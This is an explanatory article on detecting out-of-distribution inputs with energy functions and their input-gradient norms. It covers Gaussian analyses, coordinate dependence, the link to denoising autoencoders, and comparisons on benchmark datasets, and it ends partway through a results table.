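# The input-gradient norm of an energy function as a test for out-of-distribution inputs

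## Energy, input gradients and out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data (in-distribution) or not (out-of-distribution). A detector computes a score from the input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors compute the score from an energy function, which ideally has low values for inputs that resemble the training data and high values elsewhere. The score can be the energy itself or, less obviously, the norm of its gradient with respect to the input, which measures how steeply the energy changes around that input.

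Deployed models need such a check because an ordinary classifier has no way to decline an input. Its last step, the softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities over the classes in its training data, which add up to one for any input. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (Alom, Tran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from pathology, where classifiers name a tumour's type from chemical marks on its DNA. The researchers collected 33 clinical samples of tumours known to lie outside the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had got wrong. A neural network gave 14 of the 33 a confidence above 0.9, the clinical threshold for accepting a result. Because the researchers chose known errors, this proportion doesn't estimate how often the problem occurs in the clinic. But the threshold would have accepted these 14 results,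 and a wrong tumour type can lead to the wrong therapy. With a separate OOD flag, the samples could have gone to a specialist or for further molecular tests.

The usual way to detect anomalies is to model the normal data alone and treat departures from the model as anomalies. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain that most detectors aren't classifiers trained on examples of anomalies because anomalies are rare, usually unlabeled, and too varied for any collection to cover. They formally define an anomaly as any point x where the probability density of normal data, p(x), is at or below some threshold. This suggests learning p(x) from the training data and flagging inputs where it is low.

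### Energy and the missing constant

Any density that is positive everywhere can be written in terms of an energy:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

An energy-based model defines a probability density p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z without computing Z. The energy E(x) is a single number for each input, and Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. Designers have a lot of freedom, because any network that maps an input to one number can serve as E. But computing Z requires a sum over every possible input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 levels, so the sum has about 10^7398 terms. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) note in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* that for most energy functions one cannot even estimate Z reliably.

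Fortunately a detector doesn't need it. Taking logarithms gives

−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z,

and log Z is the same number for every input. If two images have energies 50 and 53, the first has e³, or about 20, times the density of the second, whatever Z may be. Flagging inputs whose density is below some τ is therefore the same as flagging inputs whose energy is above some other fixed number. In practice one finds that number by computing the energies of normal data and choosing a value that, say, 95% of them stay below. What one cannot do without Z is compare the energies of two different models, because each has its own constant.

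An ordinary classifier also supplies an energy. For K classes it outputs K numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x), the logits, and the softmax gives class k the probability exp(f_k(x)) divided by the sum of all K exponentials. Grathwohl and colleagues reinterpret exp(f_k(x))/Z as the joint density of the input x and the label k. Summing over the labels leaves a density for x alone, and matching it with the formula above gives

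E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)).

This quantity is called the free energy of the classifier, a term from physics. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) use it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* with an additional temperature parameter, which they recommend setting to 1.

The free energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the class probabilities discard. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% and a free energy of −2.41. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities but a free energy of −12.41. Liu and colleagues show an in-distribution image and an out-of-distribution image for which a classifier's top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, respectively, and the free energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The energies separated the two images much more clearly than the probabilities did. One pair is only an illustration, and how far training fixes the overall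 level of a classifier's logits is a separate question.

### The gradient with respect to the input

Keep the weights of the network fixed and change one component of the input slightly, for instance the red value of one pixel. The energy changes a little, and the ratio of the two changes is a partial derivative. The input gradient collects these derivatives for all D components:

∇ₓE(x) = (∂E/∂x₁, …, ∂E/∂x_D).

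The gradient norm is the gradient's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. For example, if a two-pixel image has derivatives 3 and 4, the norm is 5. A step of length 0.01 in the direction of steepest increase raises the energy by about 0.05, and a step of the same length in any other direction raises it by less or lowers it.

Because log Z doesn't depend on x, its gradient is zero, and ∇ₓ log p(x) = −∇ₓE(x). Statisticians call the left-hand side the score function, which can be confusing in this field because it is a vector, while a detection score is a number. The score function and the energy's input gradient point in opposite directions but have the same norm, so a detector based on the norm can use either.

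The computation is cheap. A forward pass runs the input through the network to get E(x), keeping the intermediate results. A backward pass then applies the chain rule layer by layer from the output to the input, which yields all D derivatives at once. Nudging each component separately would take 3,072 extra forward passes for the small colour image. For a classifier's free energy the result has a simple form,

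∇ₓE(x) = −Σ_k p(k|x) ∇ₓf_k(x),

an average of the gradients of the logits, weighted by the class probabilities and with the sign reversed. The norm can be small because the individual gradients are small, or because they point in different directions and cancel.

The input gradient differs from the gradient used to train a network, which readers probably know better. *End-to-End Segmentation and Classification of Zooplankton Using Shadowgraphy and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Capalbo, Letendre et al., 2026) describes the usual training routine for a network that classifies underwater images: run a batch of 128 labelled images through it, measure the error, and use backpropagation to estimate how much each weight should change. This gradient is taken with respect to the weights while the images stay fixed, so it has one component per weight. The input gradient has one component per pixel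 value, and using it leaves the network unchanged.

For energy-based models the two also differ in how they treat Z. Changing the weights θ changes the energy of every possible input, and so changes Z. The training gradient is

∂ log p(x)/∂θ = E_{x′∼p}[∂E(x′)/∂θ] − ∂E(x)/∂θ,

where the first term is an average over samples x′ from the model itself. Following this gradient lowers the energy at the training data and raises it at the model's own samples. Getting those samples is the hard part. Grathwohl and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which starts from random noise, repeatedly steps down the *input* gradient of the energy and adds a little fresh noise each time. So the input gradient does play a part in training some of these models, though only as a means of producing samples.

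### Measuring how well a detector works

Throughout, a higher detection score, whether energy or gradient norm, means a more anomalous input, and OOD inputs are the "positive" class. Many papers score in the opposite direction. For example, Grathwohl and colleagues and Liu and colleagues negate their scores so that normal inputs score higher.

The most common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input has a higher anomaly score than a random normal one (*MorphSNN*, 2026). For example, if four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four OOD inputs score 4, 6, 7 and 8, the OOD input has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs (the exception is 4 against 5), so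 the AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Multiplying all the scores in the example by −1 changes the AUROC to 1/16, or 0.06. An AUROC far below 0.5 therefore suggests that the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, treats normal inputs as the positive class and gives them the higher scores. Reversing both the classes and the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

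*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) points out, however, that a deployed detector has to work at one threshold, and that false alarms at that threshold have consequences. Many papers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95). With OOD inputs as positive, this is the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs.

Suppose a detector scores 100 normal and 100 OOD inputs. 90 of the OOD inputs score above every normal one, and the other 10 are spread evenly among the normal scores. The AUROC is high, at 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. But to catch 95 OOD inputs, the threshold must be low enough to include five of those 10, which puts it near the middle of the normal scores. The detector then flags about 50 of the 100 normal inputs, so the FPR95 is about 50%.

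FPR95 does depend on which class counts as positive. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), like Liu and colleagues, treats normal inputs as positive. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones. In the example, that threshold would catch the 90 obvious cases and miss nine or ten of the hidden ones, for an FPR95 of about 10%. Under the other convention, the same detector gets 50% on the same data, so a published FPR95 is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was used.

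### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

Most experiments on this subject use two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011), has over 600,000 labelled digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists its images as also 32 by 32 in colour, with 26,032 in the test set. The equal size makes the pair convenient because a model built for one set accepts the other without modification, even though a person would almost never confuse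 the two.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried the simple recipe on this pair. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10. A normalizing flow is an invertible network that turns images into Gaussian noise and back, and one can calculate its density exactly, with no unknown Z. They scored images in bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower score means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464, while images from SVHN, which the model was not trained on, averaged 2.389.

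Over the 3,072 values in an image, the gap of 1.075 bits comes to about 3,300 bits. In terms of average log density, the model therefore assigned a house number a likelihood 10^994 times higher than a photograph of the kind it had trained on. Outliers don't explain the average, since the whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods sits to the right of the CIFAR-10 one. Early stopping wouldn't have helped either, because the reversal was there throughout training. Nalisnick and colleagues also found it in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, and with other pairs of datasets. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 the higher likelihood. Grathwohl and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.05 for Glow's likelihood as a detector on the original pair, close to the 0 that a completely reversed ranking would get.

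Part of the explanation may lie in probability itself. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from an identity due to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Write P for the distribution of the training data, Q for the foreign distribution and p for the model. The average log density over P minus the average over Q equals

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

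The KL terms measure how far each distribution is from the model, and the entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. A good detector needs the total to be positive. Even if the model fits P perfectly, so that KL(P‖p) is zero, a foreign distribution with much lower entropy than P can make the total negative. Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose from very low values to nearly 1 once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01.

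The identity shows that a perfect model *could* fail in this way, but not that one would on this pair, since KL(Q‖p) ought to be enormous if photographs of animals and vehicles practically never look like house numbers. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, give evidence that the networks add their own bias. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several kinds of model and found smooth, plain images at the top and busy ones at the bottom. PixelCNN++'s ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by JPEG-compressed size, smallest first. The researchers then retrained Glow and the image generator iGPT on only the training image with the lowest density. Both still ranked simple images higher, with correlations of at least 0.84 to their original rankings. Training on a single complicated picture seems unlikely to explain this preference. The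 representation network DINOv2 did not fit the pattern on CIFAR-10, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its training on much larger images.

A low energy can mean that an input resembles the training data or only that it is visually simple. Grathwohl and colleagues responded by looking at the slope of the log density as well as its value. They argued that the density should change steeply around a point that has high density but lies outside the region where nearly all samples fall.

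## What the gradient norm measures when the data are Gaussian

Gaussian data are a good place to check this argument, because the energy and its gradient have exact formulas and there is no network whose errors could confuse the picture. Suppose an input has D independent components, and component i has mean zero and standard deviation s_i. Each component has a density proportional to exp(−x_i²/2s_i²). Independent densities multiply, so the exponents add, and apart from a constant

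E(x) = ½ Σ_i x_i²/s_i².

The energy takes each component's distance from its mean in standard deviations, squares it, and halves the total. Its derivative with respect to x_i is x_i/s_i², which gives

‖∇ₓE(x)‖² = Σ_i x_i²/s_i⁴.

The extra factor of 1/s_i² gives much more weight to components with small standard deviations. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 10, another has 0.1, and both are two standard deviations from their means. Each adds 2 to the energy. But the broad component adds 400/10⁴ = 0.04 to the squared gradient norm, while the narrow one adds 0.04/10⁻⁴ = 400. The gradient norm therefore mostly measures how far an input is from the mean in the directions where the training data vary least. In photographs, these directions tend to correspond to fine details, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

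When the components are correlated, the formulas above still hold along the principal components, the uncorrelated directions of the data. This follows from the gradient of the log density. *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching* (Hyvärinen, 2005) gives this gradient for any Gaussian as −M(x−μ), where μ is the mean and M is the inverse of the covariance matrix.

### Normal inputs do not have gradients near zero

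For inputs drawn from the model, the mean of x_i² is s_i². The mean energy is therefore D/2 regardless of the widths s_i, and the mean squared gradient norm is Σ 1/s_i². This sum is also the Laplacian of the energy, ΔE, which is the sum of its second derivatives. The Laplacian measures how strongly the energy curves upward around a point.

The two agree on average for any smooth density that falls off fast enough at infinity. Since p is proportional to exp(−E), its gradient is ∇p = −p∇E, and integration by parts gives

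∫ p ‖∇E‖² dx = −∫ ∇p·∇E dx = ∫ p ΔE dx.

Hyvärinen used the same integration by parts to fit models without computing Z.

Langevin dynamics gives some intuition for the result. With the standard amount of noise, the downhill steps lower the average energy at a rate equal to the mean squared gradient norm, and the noise raises it at a rate equal to the mean Laplacian. Once the samples follow the model's distribution, the two rates must be equal. Without the noise, the points move into the energy minima and the distribution collapses, a case that Wang, Xue and Dixon (2026) analyse in *Energy Generative Modeling*. So genuine samples are generally not at the minima, although Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Structured Energy Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, justified a gradient test by saying that normal data usually lie close to them.

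In high dimensions, the gradient norm is much larger at a typical input than at the energy minimum. For a standard Gaussian (every s_i equal to 1) in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the gradient is x, so its norm is the distance from the centre. This distance averages about √3072 ≈ 55 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly all samples have a gradient norm between 53 and 58. At the centre, where the density is highest, the norm is 0. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) uses this thin shell of radius √D as its example of a typical set. If the standard deviation is σ in every direction, the radius becomes σ√D, which *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) derives from the entropy, and the gradient norm on the shell becomes √D/σ.

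The centre of a Gaussian is a counterexample to the argument of Grathwohl and colleagues. It has a high density and lies outside the typical set, yet its gradient norm is zero, so a detector that flags large norms would rank it as the input least likely to be out-of-distribution. In a Gaussian model of photographs, the centre is the average photograph, a grey blur that resembles none of them. The argument works better for a tall, narrow spike of density because its sides are steep, but the gradient is still zero at the top.

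One remedy is to flag gradients that are too small as well as those that are too large. Barkley and colleagues divide the squared gradient norm by the Laplacian:

T(x) = ‖∇E(x)‖² / ΔE(x).

For the standard Gaussian, T is ‖x‖²/D, which is close to 1 for typical inputs and 0 at the centre. Their detector estimates the distribution of T on normal data and flags values that are rare there, whether high or low. In a follow-up, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) acknowledge that T need not be 1 at every typical point when the data aren't Gaussian, because the identity only concerns averages. Wang and colleagues add that the two averages can match on a set of points that doesn't follow the model's distribution.

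### Three examples with a perfect model

Even with an exact density, the choice between energy and the gradient norm as a test depends on how the OOD data differ from the in-distribution data. In the examples below, inputs have 100 independent Gaussian components. In the in-distribution data, "broad" components have a standard deviation of 10 and "narrow" ones have 0.1. The OOD data differ only in their standard deviations. Gradient norms are given as root mean squares, and both tests flag high values.

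| Normal data | OOD data | Mean energy, normal → OOD | Gradient norm, normal → OOD | AUROC, energy | AUROC, gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 broad, 90 narrow | broad spread doubled, narrow halved | 50 → 31.25 | 95 → 47 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 10 broad, 90 narrow | broad spread quadrupled, narrow halved | 50 → 91.25 | 95 → 47 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 90 broad, 10 narrow | broad spread halved, narrow doubled | 50 → 31.25 | 32 → 63 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

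In the top row, doubling a spread multiplies that component's mean contribution to the energy by 4, and halving it divides the contribution by 4, so the mean energy becomes ½(10 × 4 + 90 × ¼) = 31.25. The squared gradient norm comes almost entirely from the narrow components, which contribute 90/0.1² = 9,000 for normal data, against 0.1 from the broad ones. Halving the narrow spread cuts the squared norm to about 2,250, so the norm falls by half. Both tests therefore rank the OOD data as more normal than the data the energy function was built for.

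The failure is related to the house-number result. Nalisnick and colleagues explained that result by expanding the difference in average log density to second order, which expresses the difference through the variances of the two datasets. The expansion is exact for Gaussians with equal means. Here low variance, rather than low entropy, can give foreign data a higher likelihood under a perfect model, as *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) points out. But the variance has to be low relative to the model's variance in each direction. In the top row, the total variance of the OOD data is about four times that of the normal data, yet their energy is lower.

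Quadrupling the broad spread instead of doubling it makes the energy test work. The ten broad components then contribute 80 of the 91.25 units of mean energy, but only 1.6 of the 2,252 units of mean squared gradient norm, so the gradient test still fails completely.

With 90 broad and 10 narrow components, the outcome is reversed. The energy falls because most components have moved closer to their means. The gradient norm is insensitive to this change and doubles with the spread of the narrow components. One would expect roughly this result from foreign data that had unusual fine detail but were otherwise bland.

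There is some evidence that narrow directions matter in practice. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) studied the Mahalanobis distance, which measures each direction in standard deviations, on a network's internal features. The first nine principal components held about 70% of the variance, but a distance computed from only components 10 to 512 detected anomalies as well as the full distance did.

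The gradient norm and the energy both measure distance along each direction in standard deviations, so this scaling is weaker support for the gradient norm than it may seem. The gradient norm also gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little.

An AUROC of 0.00 also means that the gradient norm separates the two groups perfectly but ranks them in the wrong order. The ratio T averages about ¼ on the OOD data in the two examples with 90 narrow components and about 4 in the third, so a two-sided test would work in all three. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) proposes a two-sided score that adds the distances of the log density and the gradient norm from their training averages, each measured in standard deviations. In the top row of the table, a typical OOD input is 2.7 standard deviations below the average in energy and 6.7 below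 it in gradient norm.

Two-sided tests still reduce an input to one or two numbers, so an unusual input can pass. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) gives the example of the point (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0) under a standard Gaussian in five dimensions, which passes because its length is exactly typical. That point is only mildly unusual, since a component falls more than 2.2 standard deviations from the mean about once in 40 draws. In 3,072 dimensions, an input with one component at 55.4 and zeros elsewhere also passes, though a component that large would practically never occur.

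### The gap between two clusters

Real data usually form clusters, and the gradient can vanish between them. Consider an equal mixture of two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3. Apart from a constant, its energy and slope are

E(x) = (x² + 9)/2 − log cosh(3x), E′(x) = x − 3 tanh(3x).

At x = 0 the two clusters' contributions to the gradient cancel, so the slope is exactly zero. The energy there is 4.5, compared with 0.69 at a cluster centre. This difference of 3.8 means the density is 45 times lower at 0 than at the centre. The energy test therefore ranks 0 as unusual, while the gradient test ranks it as more normal than nearly every real sample.

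The blind spot is narrow in this example. The absolute slope is below its median for normal data only within about 0.09 of the midpoint, and it reaches 2.2 at a distance of 0.6. A learned energy could have a flatter ridge and so a wider blind spot.

In high dimensions a point need not be at a maximum of the energy to benefit from the cancellation. Add 3,071 standard Gaussian components to the mixture and move the clusters to −20 and 20. An input halfway between them, with ordinary values in all other components, has an energy about 199 higher than a normal input. That is five times the standard deviation of normal energies, which is 39. Its gradient norm is still about 55. (With the clusters at −3 and 3, the difference of 3.8 would be lost in the variation of the other components, and neither test would work.)

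Hyvärinen notes that a zero gradient marks any kind of extremum, and that the second derivatives show which kind it is. At the midpoint between the distant clusters, the energy curves sharply downward in one direction, which lowers the Laplacian and raises T to about 1.15. Normal inputs have a T of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

### The ranking depends on the coordinates

Suppose a dataset records a temperature, with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a length, with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. One input differs from the mean only in temperature, by 2 degrees, and another only in length, by 1 centimetre. Their energies are 2 and 0.5, and their gradient norms are 2 and 1, so both tests rank the input with the unusual temperature as more anomalous.

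Recording the length in metres instead leaves the energies at 2 and 0.5 but multiplies the derivative with respect to length by 100. The gradient norms become 2 and 100, which reverses their ranking, although the inputs themselves have not changed.

An invertible linear map y = Ax divides the density by the same constant everywhere. It therefore shifts all energies equally and keeps their order, as Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) explain in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*. But the gradient becomes A⁻ᵀ∇ₓE, and its norm can change by a different factor at each input. Converting all pixel values from a 0–255 scale to a 0–1 scale multiplies every gradient norm by 255 and so keeps the ranking of inputs by gradient norm, but dividing each colour channel by its own standard deviation can change that ranking.

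A natural choice of units is to divide each component by its standard deviation, after rotating to the principal components if necessary. This is called whitening. With y_i = x_i/s_i, the energy is ½‖y‖² and the gradient is y, so

‖∇_yE‖ = √(2E).

After whitening, the gradient norm for a Gaussian is the Mahalanobis distance, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the energy. *Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (2024) describes this distance as the length of the vector of standard deviations along each principal component. Whitening makes the gradient test independent of units, but it also removes everything that distinguished the test from the energy. In the example with 90 broad components, the gradient norm after whitening falls from 10 to 7.9 on the OOD data, and the test, which had an AUROC of 0.98 before whitening, fails. A detector that takes gradients in a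 whitened feature space can improve on the energy only to the extent that the features aren't Gaussian.

Nonlinear changes of coordinates also affect the energy ranking. If y = f(x), the density at y is p(x) divided by the Jacobian determinant of f, the factor by which f stretches volume near x. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) start from the principle that an invertible change of coordinates shouldn't affect which inputs count as anomalies, given unlimited data and a perfect model. They prove that density tests violate this principle. Under mild conditions, one can find coordinates in which the density equals almost any chosen positive function of x. Their construction changes only the last component, stretching it where the density is higher than the chosen function and compressing it where the density is lower.

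If the chosen function is constant, every input has the same energy and a gradient of zero, so neither test can separate inliers from outliers. Fixing the distribution in advance doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh can swap the densities of an inlier and an outlier while keeping the overall distribution the same, for example a standard Gaussian. The gradient norm of a standard Gaussian depends only on the density, so the swap also exchanges the two points' gradient norms.

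Ordinary conversions between coordinates can also have large effects on density, which matters because, as Le Lan and Dinh concede, people rarely tamper with input features to mislead a density test. In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) calculated how the log densities of 20 CIFAR-10 images change when colours are described by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue. The change ranged from 0.18 to 1.76 bits per dimension across the images. That range is wider than the gap of 1.075 between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow.

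Dauncey and colleagues instead use the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The Jacobian term depends on the input but not on the weights, so it disappears from this gradient but stays in the input gradient. The size of the weight gradient differs by orders of magnitude between layers, so they treat each layer separately rather than use the plain norm of the whole gradient.

Dividing the density of anomalies by the density of normal data also avoids dependence on the coordinate system, because the Jacobian cancels in the ratio. Kasieczka and colleagues compared the approaches on two-dimensional Gaussian data, with normal inputs centred at 0 and anomalies at 1 in each dimension. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow trained on normal data worked reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after a transformation that made the normal data uniform, and after the transformation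 tanh(x + 2), they ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal data. A classifier that estimates a density ratio performed equally well in all three coordinate systems.

That classifier learned from a sample in which 10% of the inputs were anomalies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that without such a sample, one generally can't infer anything about the ratio from the density of normal data. One has to assume something about the anomalies, and using raw pixel coordinates is one such assumption, though people rarely state it.

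## The 2016 anomaly detector that compared energy with its gradient

Zhai and colleagues recognised in 2016 that an outlier can have a high energy but a small gradient, as the midpoint between two clusters does. To see how much this matters, they trained neural networks as energy functions and used each network to detect anomalies in two ways, by energy and by gradient norm. They arrived at the gradient norm through the denoising autoencoder, a network that outputs a cleaned-up copy of its input rather than an energy.

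### How a denoising autoencoder learns the energy gradient

An autoencoder is a network f trained to reproduce its input. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − f(x)‖² on normal data. An anomaly detector built on it flags a new input if this error is large, on the assumption that the network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly.

A flexible network could defeat this by learning to copy every input. A denoising autoencoder discourages copying by learning to recover clean inputs from noisy ones. Training adds Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation σ to every component of the input x and minimises the average of ‖x − f(x + ε)‖². The best possible output is the average of the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probabilities given the noisy input.

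For example, suppose the data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noisy value is 2. The best guess for the clean value is 2/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6, a correction of −0.4. The noisy values have a variance of 1.25, so the slope of their energy at 2 is 2/1.25 = 1.6. The correction is exactly −σ² times this slope. The same relation holds for any data distribution with Gaussian noise:

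f*(x) = x − σ²∇E_σ(x),

where E_σ is the energy of the noisy data. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, prove that as σ shrinks, the correction divided by σ² approaches minus the energy gradient of the clean data. A network trained only to remove noise therefore learns the gradient of an energy that nobody has written down.

Score matching leads to the same place from the opposite direction. Hyvärinen proposed fitting an energy function by making the gradient of its log density match that of the data, on average over the data. The difficulty is that the data's own gradient is unknown. In 2011 Pascal Vincent solved this with noise. If x̃ is a noisy copy of x, the log density of x̃ given x has the gradient (x − x̃)/σ², an arrow pointing back to x. Averaged over all clean inputs that could have produced x̃, these arrows equal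 the gradient of the noisy data's log density. Fitting a model to the individual arrows gives the same best model as fitting it to their unknown average, much as least squares recovers a mean from scattered measurements. The error for one arrow is

‖−∇E(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖² = ‖x − [x̃ − σ²∇E(x̃)]‖² / σ⁴.

Apart from the constant 1/σ⁴, this is the loss of a denoising autoencoder whose output is the expression in square brackets. Zhai and colleagues absorb σ² into the energy, which doesn't affect the ranking of inputs by either score, and define

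f(x) = x − ∇ₓE(x).

Their simplest energy function is

E(x) = ½‖x − b′‖² − Σ_j log(1 + exp(w_j·x + b_j)).

Its gradient gives f(x) = b′ + Σ_j w_j s(w_j·x + b_j), where s is the sigmoid function. This is a standard one-hidden-layer autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode. A deeper model replaces the sum with the output of a deeper network and computes f with a backward pass. Training uses only gradient descent on the denoising loss and requires no samples from the model.

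Rearranging the definition of f gives

‖x − f(x)‖² = ‖∇ₓE(x)‖².

Flagging inputs with a large reconstruction error is therefore the same as flagging inputs with a large gradient norm. The equality is exact by construction for these networks, but for other denoising autoencoders it is approximate and includes a constant factor. Alain and Bengio had already concluded in 2012 that reconstruction error approximates the norm of the energy's gradient, whereas earlier work had treated reconstruction error as the energy itself. They also note that x − f(x) generally isn't the gradient of any function when the encoder and decoder have separate weights, although such networks gave them better results.

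The equality doesn't carry over to autoencoders trained without noise or another constraint. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, show that autoencoders can perfectly reconstruct anomalies far from the normal data. For example, a linear autoencoder keeps only a few principal components, so an input can lie arbitrarily far out along one of them and still have zero error. The fully connected networks of Zhai and colleagues don't have this problem because their sigmoids keep f(x) within fixed bounds, so the reconstruction error must grow as x moves far away.

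### Are outliers with small gradients rare?

Typical inputs aren't as close to energy minima as Zhai and colleagues assumed, but the gradient test works as long as their gradients are smaller than those of outliers. The researchers themselves raised an objection to the test, using a one-dimensional energy curve with an outlier near the peak between two valleys, where the gradient is also small.

The review *Representation Learning* (2012) had already made this objection, warning that a low reconstruction error doesn't imply a high probability, because the gradient also vanishes at minima of the density. Alain and Bengio saw this when they trained a denoising autoencoder on 10,000 points along a spiral. The correction f(x) − x pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral, so it changed direction halfway between two arms, where the reconstruction error was low. They picked the two most visually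 appealing results from several training runs, but the change of direction would occur between any two separated groups of data.

Zhai and colleagues replied that in a high-dimensional space, the probability that an outlier lies near a local maximum is exponentially small. They gave no derivation, but a simple argument supports the claim. At a local maximum, the energy must curve downward in every direction. If each of D independent directions were equally likely to curve up or down, a point with zero gradient would be a maximum with probability 1/2^D. That is about one in a thousand for 10 dimensions and one in 10^925 for the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image.

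Some of the paper's energy functions cannot have local maxima. A fully connected network depends on x only through the weighted sums in its first layer. If that layer has fewer units than x has components, x can move in some direction without changing any of the sums. Along that direction only the term ½‖x − b′‖² changes, and it curves upward.

But the gradient is also zero at saddle points, where the energy curves upward in some directions and downward in others. The coin-flip argument that maxima are rare also implies that saddle points are common, since nearly every point with zero gradient will have some directions of each kind. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, review results showing that for random functions, the ratio of saddle points to local minima grows exponentially with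 the dimension. They also located saddle points in the training error of a small neural network and found that the error around them was nearly flat in many directions. Their functions took weights rather than images as inputs, so this is only indirect evidence about energy functions.

One could also defend the reply by arguing that an outlier at a random location is unlikely to have all D derivatives small at once, whether the nearest critical point is a maximum or a saddle. However, an outlier can escape detection without a gradient near zero, as long as its gradient is no larger than those of normal inputs, as at the midpoint between two distant clusters. Outliers also don't fall at random locations. The ones that cause trouble usually resemble normal data, and may well lie between two familiar kinds of input.

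The energy may also have flat regions, since its gradient, x − f(x), is zero wherever the network copies its input. Training penalises copying only at the noisy inputs it generates, so with little noise it leaves most of the space unconstrained. Alain and Bengio report that too small a σ can cause strange behaviour away from the data, while too large a σ blurs the density. The rarity of local maxima therefore doesn't show that the gradient test is safe, and experiments are needed to measure how often it fails.

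### Energy against gradient norm on nine datasets

Zhai and colleagues trained only on normal samples and tested on a mixture of normal samples and outliers. They used a network with two fully connected layers for tabular data and a recurrent network, which reads one time step after another, for sequences. Their image network had one convolutional layer, followed by a pooling layer and a fully connected layer. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they treated images from one class as normal and images from the other classes as outliers. For Caltech-101, they treated 11 object categories as normal. The sequence and image results below come from tests with 30% outliers.

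The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where the precision P is the share of inputs assigned to the positive class that belong to it, and the recall R is the share of the positive class that the detector finds.

| Dataset | Contents | F1, energy | F1, gradient norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KDD99 | network connections, some of them attacks | 0.7399 | 0.7328 |
| Thyroid | medical records | 0.8375 | 0.8386 |
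| Usenet | newsgroup messages | 0.7475 | 0.7314 |
| CUAVE | recordings of spoken digits | 0.8402 | 0.8268 |
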